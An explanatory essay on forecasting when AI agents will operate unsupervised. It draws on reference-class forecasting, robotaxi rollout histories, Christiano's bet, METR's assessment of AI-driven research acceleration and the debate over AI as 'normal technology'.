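# Forecasting AI Agents by Comparison with Consumer Software and Safety-Critical Technology

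## What it means to forecast by comparison

Forecasting by comparison means predicting how a new thing will turn out from the record of similar, earlier things. An insurer does this when it prices a new driver's policy using the accident records of other drivers of the same age. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. People who predict the future of AI agents also forecast by comparison, though many of them never state the comparison.

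Forecasters usually want to know when an agent that works in a demonstration will do the same job in an ordinary firm. For example, a company might successfully demonstrate an agent that reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and pays the refund, and the question is when it will do so with nobody checking each payment. The demonstration is not enough to answer this, because the company chose the conditions. So the forecaster looks at how long other technologies took to get from a working demonstration to routine use. Chatbots and smartphones spread within a few years. Robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board), medical AI and the safety systems of aircraft and railways took far longer to become trusted. The choice of comparison can move the forecast by a decade.

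### The vocabulary, with a lawn mower

A robot lawn mower can illustrate the terms capability, deployment, unsupervised operation and reliability. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The mower shows its capability when it cleanly cuts a square of flat turf in the shop. Deployment means putting the system to real use, with or without a person checking its actions. It begins when a family runs the mower on their own lawn, at first with someone within reach of the stop button. Unsupervised operation means that no person approves or watches each action before it takes effect. The family reaches this stage when they go out and leave the mower running. They are persuaded to do so by the mower's reliability, which is how consistently it succeeds across repeated tries and unusual conditions, such as wet slopes and forgotten toys, rather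 than its best or average result.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, an industry or an economy, as when mowers spread from one garden in a street to most gardens in the country. It usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. Intensity of use is how much of the relevant work or time the technology accounts for. The number of households that own a mower is a poor guide to intensity of use, because it includes households that leave theirs in the shed.

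Suppose someone wants to buy a robot mower and wonders how long she will have to supervise it. She asks the ten nearby households that already own one. Those ten are her reference class, the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. If six of them were leaving the mower alone by the end of the first summer, her base rate is six in ten. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within the reference class. She could instead have asked owners of robot vacuum cleaners, most of whom might say that they stopped watching after an afternoon. Their answers would mislead her, even though the two machines steer in much the same way, because a mower has blades. Mowing where children play is safety-critical, meaning that an error can kill, injure or do other serious, irreversible harm.

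Writers on AI divide the path from laboratory to daily life at slightly different points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses "innovation" for making usable products, "adoption" for one person's or one firm's decision to use them, and "diffusion" for the wider social process that raises the level of adoption.

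### The inside view and the outside view

The argument for looking at past cases comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes how novels in general sell. They argued that people favour singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. For example, scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take even after years of missing their own deadlines, a habit Kahneman and Tversky called the "planning fallacy".

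The fallacy is partly arithmetical. A building goes up on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. Yet with ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that planners stop listing the ways a plan might fail and ask how long such projects usually take. Later work calls the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) applied the distinction to decisions in organisations, arguing that managers treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

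Kahneman learned the value of forecasting by comparison from a project of his own, which he describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had just made a similar guess, what had happened to similar teams at the same stage. The expert answered that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or needed more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

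Kahneman attributes the close match in this story to luck and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class tells the forecaster roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far off. There is some experimental support for this. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, rated their prospects 20% lower but were still overconfident.

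The outside view does not oblige a forecaster to throw away what she knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky wanted the two kinds of information combined, with weights that depend on how well impressions have predicted outcomes in the past. Write *m* for the average of the reference class, *g* for the forecaster's own guess and *r* for predictability, from 0 (her guesses tell nothing) to 1 (they are always right). Their principle then comes to:

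forecast = *m* + *r* × (*g* − *m*)

Suppose that comparable systems took an average of 60 months to get from demonstration to unsupervised operation, and that a forecaster guesses 12 after seeing an impressive demonstration. If such impressions have correlated only weakly with outcomes, say *r* = 0.3, she should forecast 60 + 0.3 × (12 − 60), or about 46 months. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people make their forecasts as extreme as their impressions, which amounts to setting *r* at 1. They also warned that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure for correcting this.

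### Flyvbjerg's method

Bent Flyvbjerg, then a planning researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark, turned the idea into a routine for budgets under the name of reference class forecasting. The method has three steps:

1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, with its extremes as well as its average.
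3. Place the new project in that distribution.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the second step, finding good past projects with valid data, as the hardest and most time-consuming part of the exercise.

For the British Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected 172 completed road projects. Of these, 40% had overrun their budgets by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. In the third step, a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overrunning adds 32% to her estimate, so a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million. If she will accept a 50% risk, she adds 15%. Forecasts of AI agents could likewise give two or three dates instead of one, such as the time by which half of the comparable systems were running unsupervised and the later time by which four in five were.

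The first recorded use of these figures was in October 2004. Edinburgh's planners had put the base cost of a proposed second tram line at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, instead applied the distribution for rail projects, which gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for a four-in-five chance. Arup considered even these estimates low because the plan was still at an early stage.

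A forecaster may depart from the reference class, since a project can be better or worse than its predecessors. But Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, insist that doing so requires objective evidence, because otherwise the optimism that the method removed returns at the last step. This happened in Edinburgh, where the promoters argued in their final business case of 2007 that an untried way of letting contracts had removed most of the risk. They allowed 15% for overruns and put the chance of exceeding that at one in ten. For rail projects in general, official guidance at the time called for an allowance of 68% to keep the chance that low. The tram overran by 52% in real terms.

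### One case, many classes

Edinburgh's planners had not ignored past projects. They had looked at several sets of them, and their trouble came from which ones they used.

| Reference class | Cases | What it implied for the tram |
|---|---|---|
| Road schemes | 3 | Add up to 44%, which the planners cut to 24% |
| Light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland | 7 | No overrun above 25% |
| Rail projects | 46 | Add 40% for an even chance of staying in budget, 57% for a four-in-five chance |

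Some of the gap arises because three roads or seven tramways are too few to show how badly things can go. Flyvbjerg and Budzier want at least 20 to 30 cases. But the planners also had an argument for avoiding the official category that covered light rail. They wrote that its data did not reflect Britain's 40 years of experience in building such lines, and a reader in 2005 might well have found that sensible. The definition of a tram doesn't settle whether to group it with roads, other trams or railways in general.

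Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that one can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. A 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons can be classed with men of 60, with smokers or with marathon runners, and these groups have different death rates. Hájek argues that the problem affects both frequentists, who define probability as how often an event occurs within a class, and rival accounts, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who says that her number merely expresses her opinion therefore still has to decide which past cases to base it on.

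Kahneman and Tversky had faced the same problem in a practical example, predicting a book's sales. A forecaster could compare the book with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. Hardcover novels provide the most data but resemble the book least. The author's other books resemble it most, but there are few of them and the new one may fall outside their range. In this example, Kahneman and Tversky preferred books on the same topic.

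Statistical methods help somewhat in choosing a reference class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier tested whether light-rail projects differ from other rail projects in their overruns, found them statistically similar, and concluded that a class of light rail alone would throw away useful data. In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that a forecaster who makes many predictions at once can use statistical methods to reduce the reference class problem efficiently, but they concede that these methods cannot solve it for an individual case. Someone forecasting when agents will run a hospital pharmacy unsupervised has only one case and hardly any similar past ones.

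### Why AI agents are hard to place

Forecasting by comparison is weak when applied to new technologies, as its inventors admitted. Kahneman and Tversky gave the time a novel product needs to reach the market as an example of a quantity for which it is difficult to find a class of comparable cases. Flyvbjerg concedes the same about unfamiliar technologies, and adds that a forecast based on precedent may miss an unprecedented outcome.

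AI agents are harder to classify because they reach users like consumer software but may do the work of safety-critical technology. A developer can release an agent to every customer on the same day, without a factory or new wiring. Sarma and colleagues report that those who expect rapid diffusion point to ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of its launch, and expect highly capable systems to help overcome the obstacles to their own deployment. Those who expect slower diffusion consider sign-ups a misleading comparison and point to regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms. Sarma and colleagues do not take a side, but they warn against assuming that past gaps between capability and deployment will hold for AI.

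The tasks AI agents can do vary far more than the way the agents are delivered. The same agent, through the same interface, can reorder printer paper or, with one more password, change a patient's prescription. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the stakes of a task govern how fast developers can learn to automate it reliably. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades to go through a similar loop of practice and improvement, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of trials. Most of the jobs people have in mind for agents, such as booking travel or serving customers, are far less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still do enough harm that developers cannot simply let an agent learn on real customers. This argument is about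 learning from live mistakes, so it has much less force where a developer can simulate the task or check the result automatically, as with much programming.

A forecaster who finds no good reference class for a date can sometimes forecast a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun, because the causes of unrealistic planning are common to many fields. For agents, a forecaster could ask by what factor the developers of earlier technologies missed their announced dates, and could put cars, medical software and railway signalling in the same class. This method corrects a developer's stated date, so it can't be used where nobody has stated one.

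A common mistake is to expect agents to spread through safety-critical work as fast as consumer software spreads. Forecasters see how quickly people took up chatbots and conclude that agents will soon dose patients or direct trains unsupervised, ignoring that earlier technologies had to spend years proving themselves for reasons that still apply. The opposite mistake is to expect delays like those of driverless cars in work that a person can easily check and undo, such as sorting files or drafting a reply.

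## Deciding whether to forecast ability, permission or use

A forecaster has to decide which event she is forecasting before she chooses past cases for comparison. "When will hospitals deploy AI agents?" has no single answer. A hospital might let an agent draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign years before it lets the agent send them to the pharmacy alone, and more years might pass before agents write most prescriptions. The question could be about ability (whether the agent can do the task), permission (whether the people responsible for the result let it act unchecked) or use (how much people use it). If she wants a date for use but looks up how long earlier systems took to get permission, her forecast will be too early, even if her reference class is good.

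### Five events that go by the name of deployment

| Event | What happens | What commonly holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | The system does the task in conditions that its developer chose | Missing capability |
| First supervised product | Customers use it while a person checks its work or stands ready to step in | Turning a demonstration into something people will buy; the supervisor's wages |
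| First unsupervised paid service | It acts for paying customers and nobody approves each action | Proof of reliability, regulators, liability |
| Service in many places | The same service runs in many cities or firms | Money, equipment, local permits |
| Large share of all activity | It does a big part of the relevant work | Price, habit, production capacity, the slow reorganisation of firms |

The list is more detailed than Narayanan and Kapoor's stages of innovation, adoption and diffusion, mainly because it marks when a person stops checking the system. The events need not come in this order. A developer can release a supervised agent in 50 countries on one day, and years can pass before anyone lets it act alone. Robotaxi developers instead removed the driver in one city and then moved to the next, because every new city needs cars and depots.

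Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began as a secret project inside Google in 2009, according to *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (Liedtke, 2026). In mid-2023 Phoenix was still the only city where it clearly offered an unsupervised service to the general public. Its cars were already driving in San Francisco without anyone at the wheel, but the company needed the California Public Utilities Commission's approval to charge for those rides, and the commission had just postponed its vote. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas, which was still well under one in a thousand of the billions of car trips Americans make each week.

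The same sequence repeats on a smaller scale in each city. Waymo started testing in Nashville in March 2025 (TTNews, *Lyft, Waymo to Offer Driverless Rides in Nashville in 2026*, 2025). That September, Waymo (2025) promised driverless operation within months and public riders the following year. It admitted invited riders from April 2026, and on 25 June Waymo (2026) opened the service to anyone with the app. Nashville took 13 months to go from testing to invited riders, and 15 months to go from testing to public access.

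Four other cities make a cleaner comparison because they started together. Waymo announced in *Ready to Ride* that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would all take their first invited riders on 24 February 2026. It opened Orlando to everyone 50 days later (*Florida's New Way to Ride*, 2026). Dallas took 161 days, Houston 177 and San Antonio 232, according to Waymo's notice for each city. The general capability of the cars can hardly explain why San Antonio waited more than four times as long as Orlando. Waymo said only that it was inviting people gradually to keep the service smooth. Its supply of cars or local driving conditions might account for the gap.

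### Paul Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a forecast whose result depends on which of these events we count. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. In July 2023 he conceded.

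Some of the bets required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within each city. Christiano's 60% forecast did not, and he had meant it to count a service like the one Waymo was running in Phoenix in 2023. When he made a new forecast that summer, he specified 10 of the 50 largest US cities.

| Wording | Position in July 2023 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| Any public service in 10 cities, invited riders included | Lost | 24 February 2026 |
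| 10 of the 50 largest cities, open to anyone | Lost: Phoenix was the only clear case | 20 August 2026 by metropolitan area, 14 October 2026 by city limits |
| More than half of commutes covered in each of 10 cities | Lost: in Christiano's view even Phoenix fell short | Nobody can tell |

Christiano lost even under the loosest wording. One generous tally from that month added every city where Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a limited service or only plans for one, and the total was still just eight cities.

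The date for the middle row depends on what counts as a city. Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta were open to anyone before 2026, though riders in Austin and Atlanta have to use Uber's app. Miami and Orlando followed on 15 April, according to Waymo's list of updates. Nashville opened in June, Dallas on 4 August and Houston on 20 August, bringing the total to ten. But Orlando has only about a third of a million people within its city limits, too few for the top 50, so it qualifies only as a metropolitan area. A judge who insists on city limits has to wait until 14 October, when San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened together. The definition of "city" therefore shifts the date by eight weeks, and the choice between access for invited riders and access for everyone shifts it by six months.

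Waymo's own statements leave the number of cities unclear. On 8 July 2026 it described a network of over 10 cities where anyone could hail a car, but its dated notices add up to eight metropolitan areas by then. It may have counted towns within one metropolitan area separately, or included cities that still had a waiting list. The larger totals in the press can also include cities with waiting lists. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the service at 14 cities in September, when Waymo was still gradually admitting people from a waiting list in the three newest, Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

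The commute wording is hard to judge because published data don't show how many commutes a service covers. Christiano defined it as the fraction of days on which the weather lets the service run, multiplied by the fraction of commute endpoints inside the service area. Suppose a service runs on 95% of days and its area contains 60% of endpoints. The product is 57%, and the city passes. But a commuter needs both ends of the journey inside the area. If homes and workplaces fall inside it independently, only 36% of commutes qualify, the product drops to 34%, and the city fails. Published figures don't help a judge choose between these calculations, because they measure land. Waymo was offering rides to teenagers across 50 square miles of Nashville in September 2026, in a city and county of roughly 500. In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds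 nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Converting either number into commutes would require a map of where people live and work.

The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Christiano's 60% forecast scores 0.36, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. In hindsight he thought he should have said 30% to 40%, which would have scored between 0.09 and 0.16. A sceptic at 10% scores 0.01. Christiano nevertheless considers 10% to have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology and the regulation were close enough by 2023 that the timing could have gone differently. A single outcome cannot show whether he is right, and his dozen bets do not help because practically the same event decided them all.

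His forecast of mid-2023 did much better. His median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, was 2.5 years away for 10 of the 50 largest cities, or around January 2026. Waymo reached 10 cities a month after that date if invited riders count, and about seven months after it if they don't. Half of all outcomes should fall after a well-placed median, so missing by seven months on a 30-month forecast is a good result. For the version with commutes he said 3.5 years, or around January 2027. That date has not arrived, and nobody will have the figures to score the forecast when it does.

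Almost three years after that forecast, when Waymo was listing 11 cities, Christiano looked at the record again. He acknowledged that some of those cities probably still had waiting lists, and guessed that his 2.5-year forecast would come true a little before the three-year mark. By the strict count, it came true about a month after that mark. He also wrote that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but towards the slow end of his own expectations, at about the 20th percentile. The sceptics he bet against were right about 2023, but their bets do not show what date they would have named instead. The claim that robotaxis beat their expectations therefore rests on his memory of those conversations.

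Christiano warned against applying the lesson to every kind of work, because he thought driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. But he did conclude that, in general, the gap between "pretty good" and good enough for real use is larger than it looks from outside.

### Does slow rollout mean weak capability?

Outsiders often cannot observe capability directly, so they infer it from rollout. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that people who blame slow diffusion for AI's modest economic effect are making excuses for what the models can't do. He reasoned that if models could do what human office workers do, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people. A model can read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that has vetted one copy can run more without the risk of hiring someone new. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies earned a tiny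 fraction of that, which Patel attributed to the models' lack of capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan hold the opposite view. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes many "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effect, such as building products, changing how organisations work and satisfying regulators. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. They and Thompson think this is what one would expect from a normal technology. The figures are also consistent with Patel's view, because weak models have the same effect on national statistics as strong models that firms are slow to adopt.

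Slow rollout is weaker evidence that an agent is incapable when a capable agent would also be likely to spread slowly. Suppose a forecaster thinks an agent is equally likely to be capable or incapable, and that an incapable agent has a 95% chance of spreading slowly in its first two years. In a hospital pharmacy, a capable agent might have an 80% chance of spreading slowly, because approval takes years either way. A slow start should then raise her probability that the agent is incapable from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. In work that people can easily check and undo, a capable agent might have a 30% chance of spreading slowly, so a slow start raises the probability to 76%. The percentages are invented, but they show why Patel's inference is much stronger for drafting replies than for dosing patients.

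Even detailed information about a service's limits may not show why they exist. In mid-2023, many Cruise customers in San Francisco could ride only between 10 pm and 5 am, in about half the city. Weak software, a cautious company or a strict regulator could each have caused these limits.

It is also unclear whether rollout has been slow. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This growth counts against the view that organisations cannot absorb new capability quickly, and better fits Patel's picture, in which buyers pay once the models are good enough. But it is weak evidence about unsupervised operation, because a company pays for tokens whether or not an employee checks the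 result. Todd adds that competition from open-source models probably holds prices below the value customers get, so revenue may understate use.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for misuse. An attacker does not have to reorganise a firm or wait for a regulator. Someone forecasting AI-assisted cyberattacks should therefore start from the date the capability arrives and add little time for diffusion, even if she expects hospitals and banks to take years to adopt the same model.

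### Does slow rollout mean slow progress?

Slow public rollout is weaker evidence of slow improvement for AI than for driverless cars. Safety concerns held back the road trials that driverless-car developers learned from, but AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for customers to adopt it.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has studied how such internal use affects the pace of research. In January 2025 it was already arguing that models can be dangerous before their public release. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the AI company Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks there, held about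 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI usage. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

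The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. Adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

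In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the unpublished version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a marked change from May, when METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and pointed out that people judge poorly how much AI speeds up their work.

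Faster coding alone can speed up research only so much. Thomas Kwa, who stresses that others at METR disagree with him, has modelled how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Discussion of his model centres on what happens when coding is no longer the slow part. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and extra code cannot replace any of it, instant coding at most doubles her output. Any further gain requires AI to help with the other work too, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

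METR's findings still show that the general inference from rollout to improvement fails. The pace of research at Anthropic rose regardless of what hospitals, banks and transport authorities were doing with its models. Rollout does matter somewhat, because revenue pays for computing power and a collapse in sales would slow research. Improvement also depends on rollout when a task can be learned only from live cases, as driving largely was.

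An acceleration of this kind shortens the wait for capability but may not shorten the wait for permission. Suppose the trend before October 2025 put some medical capability 24 months away. It would arrive in about 13 months at 1.9 times the old rate, 17 months at 1.4 times, and 22 months at 1.1 times. If hospitals and regulators then need 36 months to permit unsupervised operation, the fastest of these rates cuts the total wait from 60 months to 49, or by less than a fifth. A forecast that halved the whole 60 months would wrongly assume that safety-critical work speeds up as much as software.

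### A question that can be scored

The quarrels over Christiano's bet suggest what a forecast question needs to specify:

> By [date], at least [number] of [a list fixed today] will let [kind of system] do [task], with [what human check, if any], for [which users], according to [source]. If the source has no answer or gives conflicting ones, [rule] decides the outcome.

For the refund agent, a question about permission might read: "By 31 December 2029, at least 10 of the 50 US retailers with the highest sales in 2026 will let an AI agent pay refunds of up to $100 to any customer who asks, without an employee approving each payment, according to the retailers' published terms or public statements. Retailers that offer this only to selected customers or publish nothing about it do not count."

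Fixing the list in advance prevents an argument like the one over Orlando. The words "any customer who asks" draw the distinction that separated February from August 2026 in Waymo's case, and the $100 limit stops a retailer from qualifying with small refunds. The rule about silence matters most when the company being forecast has a commercial reason to count generously.

Ability and use need separate questions. For ability, she could ask whether an agent will handle 1,000 refund requests with no more than five errors, in a test that its developer did not design. For use, she could ask whether agents will pay more than half of those retailers' refunds without approval. Her probabilities for the same date should normally fall from one question to the next, say from 90% for ability to 50% for permission and 15% for use. If they don't, she has probably based her forecasts of permission and use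 on an impressive demonstration of ability.

For each question she should also write down the dates by which she is 20%, 50% and 80% sure the event will have happened, as Christiano did with his median in 2023, so that a near miss and a large one score differently. She should also check that someone will publish the answer. If no retailer reports what share of refunds its agents pay, she can ask instead about a figure that retailers do report, such as the number of staff who handle returns, though this measures something slightly different.

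## Which past technologies forecasters compare AI agents with

After choosing an event to forecast, forecasters of AI have mostly compared it with past cases from consumer software, general-purpose technologies (those that change most industries, as electricity did) or safety-critical systems such as driverless cars. Some instead extend the trend in what AI systems can do. Few use only one approach, because an approach that suits a chatbot rarely suits a driverless car.

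### Consumer software

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues for comparing AI with consumer software. Its author rejects the personal computer as a comparison and finds AI much closer to "social media, search, or the smartphone", which spread within years. The author adds that surveys of how many adults use AI leave out firms that build the models into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users.

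The comparison with search engines fits how AI reaches people, but it is a poor guide to unsupervised operation. Nobody had to trust a search engine to spend their money, so the history of search engines doesn't include the event most forecasters of agents care about, which is people beginning to trust software to act unsupervised. The think tank RethinkX drew a similar inference in 2017, when it forecast that robotaxis would take over American car travel within a decade of approval.

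*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about diffusion, but argues that the slowness of institutions is not evidence about the technology itself. That is a fair point about how much AI will eventually change, but it doesn't help someone forecast when a hospital will let an agent act alone, because the answer depends partly on how slow the hospital is.

### Electricity and "normal technology"

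Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" gives the fullest argument for comparing AI with electricity. They use "normal" to mean that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not mean minor.

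Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes invention (developing new methods, such as large language models) as the first stage on the path to those effects, before innovation, adoption and diffusion. The stages feed back into one another because developers learn what to fix when people use a product. A sudden advance in methods therefore need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

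Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety-critical work comes from an earlier paper, for which they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. These included predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods were rare, and none used a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in such work trails innovation by decades. They attribute this mainly to safety, because testers cannot foresee every condition in which a complex model will be used, as hospitals found with a sepsis alarm from the software company Epic.

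Safety concerns also slow learning, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between driverless cars and AlphaZero. A car that drives better can go out in more realistic traffic and collect better data, which its developers use to improve it again. Each round of that loop puts people at risk, whereas AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only three hours of playing against itself, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

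Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits outside safety-critical work. Much of what a firm knows was never written down, so an agent cannot learn it by reading. Developers may have to repeat trial and correction in every industry and, for complicated tasks, in every firm. Privacy concerns restrict what an agent in one firm can learn from another firm's data. People also need time to change their habits, even when a product is free and immediately available.

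Their historical precedent for these limits is electrification. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

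The 50 predictive systems give forecasters better evidence than electrification does, because electrification is a single case. But all 50 help an institution judge individuals, so they are a doubtful guide to an agent that files invoices. Electrification differs from agents too, because it required new buildings. The remaining similarity is that work is reorganised slowly, and nobody knows how much of David's 40 years that reorganisation took.

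As part of their forecast for high-stakes work, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must regulate new uses of AI in such work, as regulators curbed automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. If governments don't, agents could spread through it faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, even if they are right about everything else.

### The critics and the replies

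The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, answers them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It mainly argues that they studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor in the 2010s needed its medical director's approval, millions of dollars, IT staff and training sessions. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only needs to open a browser. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. On this view, the 50 predictive systems belong to an outdated kind of AI.

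These figures are strong evidence that supervised use can bypass institutions, but weak evidence about unsupervised operation, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for problems still signs the prescription and takes the blame. The figures also count users without measuring how much each person uses AI.

The argument about aggressive adopters is strongest where a bold firm can take customers from a careful one. Second Thoughts mentions nimble startups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore rules the way Uber ignored taxi laws. A hospital has less freedom to take risks because it can lose its licence or its insurance.

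The AI Futures Project also disputes the explanation of why driverless cars took so long. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours of practice. The group argues that if AI needs decades, this is probably because it learns less from each example than people do, and future AI need not share that weakness. This is a good objection to the claim that learning must take a long time, but it doesn't remove the need for proof that a system drives safely. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because people know roughly how human drivers behave. A new kind of driver has no such record and would have to build one even if it learned to drive in an afternoon.

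Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, and that highly general AI will have to learn from contact with the real world. They concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

Both sides compare AI mostly with technologies that succeeded. Second Thoughts notes that the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printing also attracted big claims and have more or less fizzled. A forecaster who compares agents only with successes such as electricity and the smartphone is assuming that agents will spread and estimating only when they will.

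### Extending a trend: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon afterwards build systems far beyond human ability. Its dates do not come from the history of any earlier technology. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explained that the scenario's timeline resembled the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. The team accepted that such a detailed story was unlikely to come true exactly, but valued the detail because it gave them specific hypotheses.

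Forecasters who write a detailed scenario can later estimate how fast reality is moving along it and adjust their dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) does this and puts reality at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It also counts some clear misses, including the public's interest in AI and a prediction that China would pool its AI projects by mid-2026.

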